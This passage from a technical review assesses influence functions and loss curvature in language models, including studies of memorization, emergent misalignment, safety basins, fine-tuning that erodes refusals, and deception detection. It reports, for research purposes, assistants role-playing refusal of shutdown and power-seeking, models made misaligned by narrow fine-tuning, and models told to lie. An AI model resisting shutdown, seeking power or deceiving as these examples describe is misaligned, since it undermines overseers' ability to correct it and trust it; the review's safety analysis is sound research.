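Unrolled differentiation treats the whole training run as a function of the weights on the training examples, and differentiates the final output with respect to each weight. Unlike the influence formula, this derivative doesn't require a unique minimum or training to convergence. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it exactly. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, their method adds up the group's derivatives and reverses the sign. Its predictions are nearly perfect by the standard measures. This suggests that the modest scores of influence functions come mostly from their approximations and assumptions, and that the effect of removing data is close to linear, at least in the cases tested.

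This approach requires differentiating through every training step for each query. Sindlinger and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because they scale poorly to many queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends MAGIC to handle many queries together. SOURCE, which needs less computation, divides training into a few segments and assumes that G and the gradients stay constant within each one. It still needs inverse products, and ASTRA improved its scores too in most settings.

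*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025) replaces the inverse Hessian with random sampling. The method samples weights near their trained values using SGLD, the random walk used to estimate the local learning coefficient, and records the losses on the training example and the query at each sample. The influence score is the covariance between these two losses. If they rise and fall together, the training example probably helps the model with the query.

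The inverse Hessian is still there implicitly. In a quadratic basin, the displacement of the weights has covariance (nβH + γI)⁻¹, where γ is the strength of the pull towards the trained weights and β is the sampler's inverse temperature. The covariance of the two losses is then approximately

g_qᵀ(nβH + γI)⁻¹g_m,

which is a damped influence score with damping γ/(nβ), apart from a constant factor. The walk also takes a long time to spread out in flat directions, so a short run adds hidden damping, much as stopping LiSSA early does. In steeper or more irregular basins the covariance also includes effects that a quadratic leaves out.

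Random error is a further limit. The correlation between two unrelated losses over 2,000 independent samples has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and successive steps of a random walk are far from independent. This noise could easily hide weak influences.

On CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues found that the method's linear datamodeling scores matched EK-FAC's within the margin of error on larger training sets and were slightly better on smaller ones, but the method took about five times as long. It did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. For the largest Pythia models, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at scoring 400 texts against 18 queries. They didn't retrain those models, so the comparison shows only that the method computes influence scores faster.

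## Do the findings drawn from influence functions hold up?

Influence-function findings about the kinds of text that shape a language model's answers mostly hold up, because they depend only on a rough ranking of the training data. Claims that a particular text taught a model a particular fact are much weaker.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied EK-FAC to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Each of their queries consisted of a prompt and a completion, such as an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down. For most experiments they scanned at least 10 million training texts of 512 tokens each, and estimated how much adding another copy of each text would raise the log-probability of the completion. They drew four main conclusions:

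- Many texts contribute to each answer.
- Influences become more abstract as models grow.
- Reversing the order of the words removes most of a text's influence.
- When an assistant role-plays a self-interested AI, it imitates themes in the training data and does not copy single texts.

They checked the scores against the PBRF, the local response that damped influence scores approximate. On small networks and the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC's scores correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's, and better than plain dot products of gradients. They did not report this test for the larger models, and retraining a language model would have taken too much compute. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they simplified the curvature further by splitting each of EK-FAC's matrices into two blocks.

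The scores describe pretrained models, but many of the completions came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The scores can therefore help explain why a response was possible before fine-tuning, but not why fine-tuning made it likely.

### What a rough ranking can show

As with sharpness, an error that multiplies every score by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. Errors that vary from text to text change the ranking, but they partly cancel in an average over many texts, unless they consistently raise the scores of one kind of text.

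Suppose estimated and true scores have a correlation of 0.5, the level that Wang and colleagues often reached in retraining tests. (Those tests removed random halves of the data, but the correlation across individual examples is about the same if the examples' effects add up.) If the scores are normally distributed, the top-ranked of 10 million texts has an estimated score about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. Its true score is on average only 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, which is still in the top 0.5% but lower than the true scores of about 47,000 other texts.

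The top of such a list can show what kind of text is influential, but it will rarely identify the most influential text. Real influence scores have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so an exceptionally influential text would stand out more than this calculation suggests.

### Many texts contribute to each answer

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12 to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no text scored above 1 for any of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted. A score of 1 means one more copy of the text would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. A completion several sentences long is so improbable to begin with that no single text with a score of 1 could explain it.

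This argument uses the size of the scores, not just their order, but it leaves a wide margin for error. If the completion has a log-probability of −50 without the training texts in question, a score of 0.1 accounts for 0.2% of the increase needed to make it certain. The scores would have to be 500 times too small for one text to account for all of it. Damping makes an error that large unlikely. Grosse and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue, so mistaking a flat direction for one of average curvature makes its contribution only 11 times too small.

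More seriously, a low score does not rule out memorization. As a check, Grosse and colleagues used six famous passages that the assistant could recite, and the top texts always contained the exact passage. The highest score was 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address but only 0.009 for the opening line of *Anna Karenina*. The model probably already predicts that line with near certainty, so the line's gradient is tiny and another copy would add little. The evidence against copying in ordinary answers therefore comes from the content of the top texts, in which Grosse and colleagues found no clear copies of the assistant's sentences.

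The search covered only part of the training data, and the highest scores follow a power law, so a larger search would find higher ones. For the shutdown query, the fitted exponent implies that searching ten times as many texts would raise the top score about threefold or sixfold, depending on which of the paper's two definitions of the exponent applies. A separate search for texts that shared words with the query partly makes up for the limited coverage, because it would easily find copied sentences.

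### Larger models and more abstract influences

For the shutdown query, the top 20 texts for the smallest model shared short phrases with the query but had little to do with its meaning. The top text for the largest model was a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay. Grosse and colleagues saw similar changes for queries about mathematics, programming and satire. Crowdworkers in their study read the top texts for seven queries and found most of the texts relevant.

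One test relied less on human judgement. The researchers took the ten most influential English texts for each of two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same texts for influence on the translations. That influence was almost zero in the smallest model and grew with model size.

Curvature errors probably did not create this trend. In the 810-million-parameter model, leaving out the curvature produced top texts with no noticeable connection to the query. This suggests that worse curvature estimates make the top texts less relevant, yet the largest model had the crudest estimate and the most relevant texts.

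The selection of examples is a greater concern. Grosse and colleagues filtered out texts whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, since these often looked irrelevant, but they did not know whether such texts reflected an error or a real effect. Some of the examples they printed ranked second, third or fourth by influence.

### Reversed word order

To test whether word order affects influence, Grosse and colleagues invented facts, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff." They worded each fact in different ways as training sentences and scored each sentence's influence on the model's ability to complete the statement with the name. Rewordings kept their influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the rest of the statement made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from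 the name alone.

They found the same pattern for translation. Texts with English followed by Mandarin influenced English-to-Mandarin translation far more than the same texts in reverse order. They reported that reversing the order reduced influence by a factor of ten or more, but in their printed example the score fell only from 0.116 to 0.030. Mandarin text alone scored 0.020.

These comparisons tolerate a lot of error because both versions of a sentence use the same estimate of the inverse for the query. But EK-FAC could exaggerate the effect. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model represents the words it has read in its lower layers and predicts the next words in its upper layers, so what it learns in one place does not carry over to the other. EK-FAC ignores curvature between layers, so in its estimate a gradient in the lower layers cannot change the weights of the upper ones. The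 scores could therefore leave out some transfer between layers.

Evidence from actual training, which does not depend on any estimate of the Hessian, removes most of this doubt. Later in 2023, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned language models on invented statements written in one order. When a question reversed that order, the models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

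### Role-play about AI motives

Grosse and colleagues examined three answers in which an early assistant sounded like a misaligned AI. In one it refused to be shut down, in another it planned to make paperclips until resources ran out, and in the third it said it wanted to gain power. For the largest model, the training texts ranked most influential for the shutdown answer were mostly science fiction about humanlike machines. For the other two answers, they were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI. None of these texts contained a sentence nearly identical to one in the answers.

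The researchers conclude that the assistant was imitating themes from its training data. They call the results weak evidence against the more worrying explanation that it was planning how to reach a goal. The evidence is weak because, if planning ability came from a huge number of texts, none of them would stand out in an influence ranking.

The conclusion about themes depends only on the right kinds of text ranking near the top, so moderate curvature errors should not overturn it. It is less clear which feature of the answer those texts influenced. A text about a lonely computer might make any conversation about shutting down an AI more likely, including one in which the AI agrees to be shut down. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Kowal and colleagues (2026) found a general problem of this kind, in which scores based on the loss of an answer tended to find texts about generic concepts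 in the query. Scores based on a measure of the target trait itself found relevant texts more directly.

A simple check would be to score the same texts for an answer in which the assistant consents to being shut down, and subtract those scores from the scores for refusal. Texts that made refusal in particular more likely would remain at the top.

### Removing a pattern and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues used this kind of subtraction in November 2026, in the most direct test so far of whether influence functions find relevant training data. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, in four steps:

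1. Train one model on all the data and another without the sentences that contain a chosen grammatical pattern or fact.
2. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Score about 5 million training sentences by their influence on the right answer minus their influence on a wrong one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself".
4. Count how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contain the pattern or fact.

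The table gives results for the models with the most training data. "Answers lost" are the questions kept in step 2, and "answers gained" are the questions that only the model with less data got right.

| Removed from training | Top ten containing it, best influence method | Answers lost | Answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" | 86% | 69 | 1 |
| Words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation | 51% | 33 | 1 |
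| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | 50% | 191 | 49 |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% | 354 | 103 |
| Facts, mixed public-domain text | 35% | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | 261 | 158 |

Even the lowest figure is far above chance, because the sentences removed for all the facts combined made up at most 1.2% of either corpus. But most of the top sentences for a fact lacked one or both of its parts. On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one part, such as Paris without France. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which ranked high partly because the method scales every gradient to the same length.

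Many sentences without the target pattern were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn to match "himself" to "boy". The filters also made mistakes. In a hand check of the filter for the "Which girls ran?" pattern, 62% of the sentences it removed should have been removed, and it caught 62% of the sentences it should have caught.

For reflexives and words like "anymore", ranking sentences by their influence on the right answer, without subtracting their influence on the wrong one, found the pattern much less often. Someone tracing an unexpected answer from a large model has no ready-made wrong answer that differs in exactly one respect, so these results may be better than one would get in practice.

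Correcting for curvature helped with grammar. K-FAC was the best influence method for all four patterns, while scores with no curvature correction reached only 77%, 35%, 37% and 12%, in the order of the table. For facts, the best method was TrackStar, which estimates curvature directly from compressed gradients.

The way the estimate was implemented hardly affected these percentages, though it could greatly change the order of individual sentences. In an appendix, Sindlinger and colleagues compared several ways of applying K-FAC and EK-FAC on 16 pairs of sentences per pattern. K-FAC and EK-FAC gave almost the same ranking, with correlations of at least 0.97. But when they kept full gradients for the training texts and compressed only the query's, as Grosse and colleagues had done, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the others. Even then, the share of top-ten sentences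 containing the pattern was at most 6 percentage points below the best method's.

Sindlinger and colleagues describe a separate test that supports the same conclusion. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* removed the most influential sentences that did not contain the target pattern and retrained the model. Accuracy fell more than it did after removing the same number of random sentences. Influence scores can therefore identify useful groups of sentences even when the ranking within each group is unreliable.

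### Noise from retraining

The last column of the table shows another source of error. Removing the sentences about a fact should not help a model answer questions about it, yet the model trained without those sentences got 158 Wikipedia facts right that the other model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute some of these gains to the removal of competing answers. Others are probably due to chance, because the two models saw their training data in different orders. If chance gains and chance losses are equally common, up to about 60% of the lost facts may have little to do with the removed sentences. Recovery was generally lowest where gains were most common relative to losses, but six rows are too few to establish a connection.

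Sindlinger and colleagues cite Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) for the broader point that the effect of removing one example is very sensitive to randomness in training. Two runs on identical data can differ because of their initial weights, the order of the batches and the activations that dropout switches off. Suppose removing a text lowers the log-probability of an answer by 0.01 on average, and results from runs on the same data have a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between one run with the text and one without it has a standard deviation of 0.14, or 14 times the effect. Estimating the effect with a standard error half its size would take 800 runs with the text and 800 without it.

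The same noise limits how well any method can agree with retraining, just as measurement error weakens the correlation between sharpness and test error. Suppose removing different sets of examples causes a quarter as much variance in an answer as changing the random seed. Even perfect predictions of the average effect would then correlate at only 0.45 with results from one seed per set, and at 0.85 with averages over ten seeds per set. A low correlation with single retraining runs is therefore poor evidence that the influence scores are wrong. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose studying how training data changes the distribution of outcomes over many runs, rather than the outcome of one run.

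Influence scores also contain this noise because they come from one trained model. This may be why averaging over several models helped Wang and colleagues. Grosse and colleagues had one model of each size, so a different random seed might have changed which texts ranked highest. It would probably have had less effect on the kinds of text that came up across many queries.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached a more negative conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, finding that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They gave three reasons. The first is error in the inverse Hessian-vector product, which better algorithms can reduce. The second is that fine-tuning may not have converged, and the third is that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. A perfect estimate of the inverse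 Hessian would not solve the last two problems.

### Why keyword search can be better at finding facts

Sindlinger and colleagues summarize three studies of whether influence functions can find the documents that state a fact. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) found that BM25, a standard form of keyword search, did better than a gradient-based method. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that BM25 also beat their own method, TrackStar, at finding texts that entail a fact. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases.

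In the removal test, BM25 found reflexives perfectly, which is unsurprising when the right and wrong sentences differ only in a word such as "himself". It did worse than influence functions on facts, but the subtraction put it at a disadvantage there. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 ranked any sentence about France highly. When Sindlinger and colleagues used only the correct statement, BM25 improved substantially.

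A model can learn a fact from text other than the sentences that state it. Removing the sentences about the tested facts lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points on the public-domain text, from about 19%, and by 3.2 on Wikipedia, from about 21%. The models may have guessed some answers from the frequency of names, or learned them from related facts. When an influence function ranks a sentence about France above one that states its capital, the ranking may correctly reflect how the model learned. Keyword search is better for finding a source for a claim, but it is not necessarily a better measure of influence.

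Ruis and colleagues also argued that reasoning draws on procedural knowledge, meaning documents that show how to carry out a type of task. This claim depends on averages, because a document that shows a method should help with many problems that use it. Averaging would largely cancel random errors in individual scores, but not systematic ones. For example, if the estimated inverse Hessian failed to suppress steep directions that all mathematical texts share, any mathematical text would seem to help with every mathematical problem. Finding the same pattern with a more accurate inverse would rule this out.

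### Finding bad labels

Some practical uses of influence functions require only a list of suspicious examples for people to check. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched for biased labels in the data used to train reward models, which learn to score an assistant's responses from human preferences. They took 15,000 comparisons and switched 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses in one case, and 4.2% to favour more flattering responses in the other. They flagged every comparison whose influence on a set of trusted examples passed a threshold. This worked better than asking GPT-4o to find the biased labels or using several methods for detecting outliers.

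The curvature estimate used to detect biased labels was very rough. The correct calculation averages the curvature over all examples and then inverts it, but this method inverts the curvature of each example separately and averages the results. Suppose there is one parameter, two examples with squared gradients of 0 and 2, and a damping of 0.1. The correct inverse is 1/1.1, or 0.91, while the average of the separate inverses is 5.2. The method also compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to 65,000. The detector could still work because biased labels only had to score higher than most others.

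When Min and colleagues applied the method to the original labels, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled. How much the method helps depends on how many of 100 random comparisons the same annotators would judge mislabelled. A false alarm wastes only the time it takes to check, so even large curvature errors would do limited harm here.

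## What does curvature reveal about memorization and misaligned behaviour?

Even rough curvature estimates can identify weights that a language model uses to reproduce memorized text, and removing those weights stops most of it. The evidence about misaligned behaviour is weaker. The best of it comes from retraining experiments, and the curvature measurements add little. No published study appears to link the Hessian to deception or hidden goals.

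### Removing low-curvature weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied memorization by editing OLMo-2 7B. They split weight matrices into components and estimated each component's curvature with K-FAC, the version of EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, using about 20 million tokens. They edited two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of each matrix's total curvature and setting the rest to zero.

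Removing flat directions to suppress memorization is consistent with earlier studies, which found that the loss on a memorized example is sharply curved. The loss on each memorized example is sharp in its own direction, and averaging over the data makes these directions look flat. Suppose 1,000 examples depend on one shared direction with curvature 1, and one of them, which is memorized, also depends on a direction of its own with curvature 100. The average curvature is 1 in the shared direction and only 0.1 in the memorized example's direction.

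| Test of OLMo-2 7B | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Famous quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Trivia questions answered from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

These figures come without standard errors, but we can estimate the sampling error from the number of test items. With about 500 passages and 512 quotations, the recitation rates after the edit have standard errors of about 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points, so chance cannot explain drops of more than 80 points. The gain on Boolean expressions could easily be chance. It is 12 questions out of 250, or about 1.3 standard errors if we treat the two results as separate samples, and it was the largest gain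 among 27 reasoning tasks.

The method uses no random probes, so it has no probe error. K-FAC's other errors could put a component on the wrong side of the cutoff and make the edit less selective. These errors cannot create a false drop in recitation, because Merullo and colleagues measured recitation from the edited model's output. They warn that their smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unreliable, but the edit removes those components anyway because they are far below the cutoff.

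It is less clear how much of the effect depends on curvature. Merullo and colleagues tried another edit based on the singular value decomposition (SVD), which sorts a matrix's components by size and needs no data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it worked about as well as the K-FAC edit, leaving 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations. The two methods edited different layers, so the comparison does not isolate curvature. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the K-FAC edit left 27.7% of the quotations and the SVD edit left 39.6%, a difference of more than four standard errors.

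Exact recitation is also a stricter test than most benchmark questions, because one wrong token in a 48-token passage counts as a failure. If an edit left each token correct 93% of the time, and the errors were independent, the model would recite only about 3% of the passages correctly. The table therefore probably exaggerates the contrast between memorization and reasoning.

A test on image classifiers avoids this problem. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomly reassigned, so that the model could fit those images only by memorizing them. The K-FAC edit cut the share of these images that received their memorized label from 81.6% to 3.5%. It raised the share that received their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%, and accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. The edit based on component size raised these two figures to only 58.9% and 67.8%.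 This is the best evidence that curvature helps separate memorization from generalization.

### Narrow and general misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one field can make it misaligned in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues' *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) investigates why models learn the general behaviour. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To confine the misbehaviour to medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers in other fields. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

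They trained narrow and general versions of three small additions to the model: a single vector added to its activations, and two sizes of LoRA adapter, which adds a low-rank matrix to existing weights. They then ran three tests on them:

- Rescaling the trained parameters showed that the general versions reached a lower loss on the medical data, and did so with smaller parameters.
- Adding random noise to the parameters raised the loss faster in the narrow versions.
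- Removing the penalty and continuing to train turned the narrow versions into general ones.

Only the noise test gives evidence about curvature, and it has several weaknesses. It replaced the trained parameters x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is noise perpendicular to x. If y has the same length as x, larger parameters receive more noise. Doubling their length would then quadruple the increase in loss at the same curvature, and the narrow versions generally needed larger parameters. The formula also shrinks x slightly, which changes the loss wherever the loss has a slope. The narrow versions were not at a minimum of the medical loss, so this could affect their results.

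The post's text gives neither the number of noise draws nor error bars. The narrow version did worse in all three comparisons, but that would happen by chance one time in eight. A fairer test would add noise of the same absolute length to both versions, over many draws.

The continued training is much stronger evidence because it is a causal test that needs no estimate of curvature. It shows that the medical loss decreases along a path from the narrow solution to the general one, but not that the general solution lies in a flatter region.

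In the comments on the post, a member of the team suggested why the general solution has the lower loss. A narrow model has to recognize medical questions, and even rare mistakes can add a lot to the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the general model gives the bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.5 on every question, for a loss of 0.69. If the narrow model gives it 0.6 on 95% of questions but 0.001 on the rest, its loss is 0.83, although its average probability is higher. Another commenter doubted that a model would often fail to recognize a medical question. Turner and colleagues had not yet tested the explanation.

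*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found emergent misalignment more brittle than earlier work suggested. Its models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, and changes in their internal representations did not track whether their behaviour was becoming more or less misaligned. This finding and the earlier ones can both be true, because a general solution can be more stable than a narrow one and still be easy to undo with the right data.

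### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* that aligned models lie in a "safety basin", a region of weights in which the model keeps refusing harmful requests. They moved the weights of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters along random directions, by up to half the length of each layer's weights, and tested the models on 80 harmful requests. The refusal rate held steady near the original weights, then collapsed abruptly farther away. Their VISAGE score is roughly the percentage of requests refused, averaged along three random directions.

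Peng and colleagues proposed that a higher score means a model stays safer after fine-tuning. Llama-2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama-2 complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. The 4-point difference is about two standard errors. With only two models, a score unrelated to safety would rank them correctly half the time.

The score has no reported standard error. Another table in the paper lists Vicuna's score as 77.4, apparently under the same conditions, and that discrepancy is a third as large as the gap between the two models. Removing the default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, had a clearly larger effect, lowering one Mistral model's score from 74.1 to 20.8. The basin therefore depends on the prompt as well as the weights.

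*AsFT* (2025) formally defines a safety basin as a region within a two-dimensional slice along random directions, but fine-tuning does not move the weights in a random direction. For Qwen2.5-7B, *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a basin radius of about 251 in random directions, which corresponds to noise of 0.003 per weight. Fine-tuning on harmful answers, which quickly destroys the model's refusals, moved the weights by only 0.071, about 1/3,500 of that radius. A basin that is wide in random directions therefore does not protect a model against fine-tuning in a harmful direction.

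Chen and colleagues used 100,000 noise samples to show with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. The sampling error is only about a quarter of a percentage point. The uncertainty in the noise level matters far more, because it makes the basin's size uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The paper's worked example uses 0.003, an appendix gives 0.03 for the same example, and the reported benchmark values show perfect safety only up to 0.001.

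They also prove that a basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, including the worst case. If a model with noise of size σ in its weights scores p on average, its score after the weights move a distance d is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the guarantee keeps the score above 0.5 only for movements shorter than about 0.004. The smallest fine-tuning run in their comparison moved the weights 18 times that far. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region.

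A safety basin is also a basin in a safety score, not in the training loss. Chen and colleagues found a flat floor when they marked each answer right or wrong, but likelihoods changed smoothly. A model that always picks its most probable next word keeps refusing until another word becomes more probable than the refusal. On a fixed set of requests, the score is constant between these switches, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere and cannot show where the basin's edge is. Chen and colleagues argue that this explains only part of the flatness, because inside the basin the wording of answers often changed while the final answer stayed correct.

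They also propose a geometric explanation of emergent misalignment. The safety basin was much narrower along the gradient from training on insecure code than along the gradient from secure code, while general knowledge scores held up equally well along both. This comparison covers one pair of directions in one model. Training on insecure code damages safety more than knowledge, and the comparison describes this difference without explaining it.

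### Drift towards sensitive directions

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals too. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, blame the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. They assume that refusals depend on a few directions with high curvature, and that fine-tuning starts out perpendicular to these. If g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, then after a short training time t the weights have moved by

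−tg + ½t²Hg.

Suppose g has no component in a sensitive direction but Hg has a component of 0.1. The weights then move 0.05t² in that direction. If the safety loss has a curvature of 100 in that direction, the damage is ½ × 100 × (0.05t²)² = 0.125t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

This fourth-power law holds only if the initial overlap is extremely small. If g had a component of just 0.01 in the sensitive direction, the direct movement would exceed the movement from curvature until t = 0.2, and the early damage would grow roughly as t².

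Springer and colleagues did not measure whether Hg points towards the sensitive directions in real models, which is the key question. They call the required curvature analysis computationally prohibitive. That would be true of computing all of H, but computing Hg takes only one Hessian-vector product. The dot products of Hg with the gradients of safe answers would show how strongly it points towards the sensitive directions.

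They measured an overlap score instead. For each weight matrix, they compressed the gradients to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, then used 100 safe answers to estimate G, the Gauss-Newton matrix of the safety loss. The score is ΔwᵀGΔw, where Δw is the compressed change in the weights after fine-tuning.

If each answer contributes one gradient, this estimate can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the true matrix looks like. That limit may explain the sharp fall in its eigenvalues, which Springer and colleagues take as support for their assumption that only a few directions matter. The projection also adds a random error to each dot product, equal to about 1/64 of the product of the two vectors' lengths. An update perpendicular to every safety gradient would still get a positive score, so the score would grow with the square of the update's length even then. Dividing each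 score by that squared length would show whether the update's direction matters or only its length.

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two models on seven datasets and rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5. When they trained all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B, harmfulness rose from 1.1 to 1.4–1.8 after training on benign datasets and to 3.7–4.5 after training on the others. The overlap score separated the two groups, except for one dataset that raised harmfulness to 3.7 but had an overlap score similar to those of the benign datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest projection noise as one possible reason. With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

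The experiments therefore show a correlation in one kind of fine-tuning but do not test the proposed mechanism. They also do not show that harm is inevitable, since fine-tuning with LoRA on two harmless datasets left the Llama model's harmfulness at 1.10, compared with 1.11 before.

### Whether flatter solutions last longer

Changing the training method tests more directly whether flatness protects a model. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) applied SAM, the sharpness-aware training method, to unlearning (training that removes selected knowledge) and found that the removed knowledge became harder to restore by further training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that an adaptive form of SAM preserved more refusals when the fine-tuning set was small, but was less effective with 5,000 examples.

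Chen and colleagues added noise to the weights of a 127-million-parameter model throughout pre-training. When they later fine-tuned it on instructions, its loss on the kind of text used in pre-training rose by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for a model trained normally. They did not measure refusals in this experiment.

These results suggest that methods designed to find flat solutions can slow the forgetting of earlier training, at least for a while. They do not prove that flatness is the cause, because each method also changes other properties of the model. LoRA also helped in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, although it restricts the update rather than seeking flat regions. A stronger test would compare models that differ in sharpness but had the same amount of safety training and performed equally well before fine-tuning.

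Measuring flatness in such a test would be subject to the usual errors. *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting fine-tuning results, averages the rise in loss under random noise, on the grounds that Hessian-trace estimators are unstable and need too much computation for language models. But the average rise under small noise also estimates the trace, up to a constant factor, and has the same probe error.

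The measured rise in loss also has an error of about σ‖g‖ from the slope, where g is the gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each weight. For Llama-1 7B, whose Hessian trace is about 40,000, this error is 5% of the expected rise at σ = 0.001 and 50% at σ = 0.0001 if the gradient has length 1. Measuring the rise once with the noise added and once with the same noise subtracted, then averaging the two results, would cancel this error.

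*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses changes in the diagonal of H to assess how unlearning has affected a model. It estimates the diagonal with sign probes and finite differences, moving every weight by 0.001 at once. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the total distance is about 32, more than 30,000 times the length of the steps that revealed separate outliers in Pythia-160M. Over such a long interval, the result may differ greatly from the curvature at the model's actual weights. Each estimated diagonal entry also contains noise from the rest of its row, though using the same probes before and after unlearning would reduce this noise.

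### Deception and hidden goals

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether the trace, sharpness or spectrum of the loss Hessian differs in models that deceive or pursue hidden goals. Some papers on deception use similar geometric terms for other quantities. For example, *Curved Inference II* (Manson, 2025) measures the curvature of the path that a model's internal activations follow as it processes text. With more precise measurement, the p-value for some deceptive strategies fell from 0.555 to 0.048, which is weak evidence when a study tests several strategies.

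*Rift* (2026) measures the rank of hidden states, roughly the number of independent directions they occupy. In three instruction-tuned models, this rank was 1.4 to 2.6 times as high when the model had been told to lie as when it answered the same questions honestly. Without paired honest and dishonest answers to compare, the measure could fail to distinguish deception from uncertainty in the smallest model. Neither paper uses second derivatives of the loss.

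The average Hessian would probably be poor at detecting behaviour that a model rarely shows, for the same reason that memorized examples end up in flat directions. If a hidden behaviour appears on one text in ten million, and the loss on those texts has a curvature of 1,000 in some direction, they add only 0.0001 to the average. That is close to the mean eigenvalue of Mistral 7B and far below what Lanczos can resolve. Computing the Hessian only on texts that trigger the behaviour would avoid this dilution, but a researcher would first have to know what triggers it.
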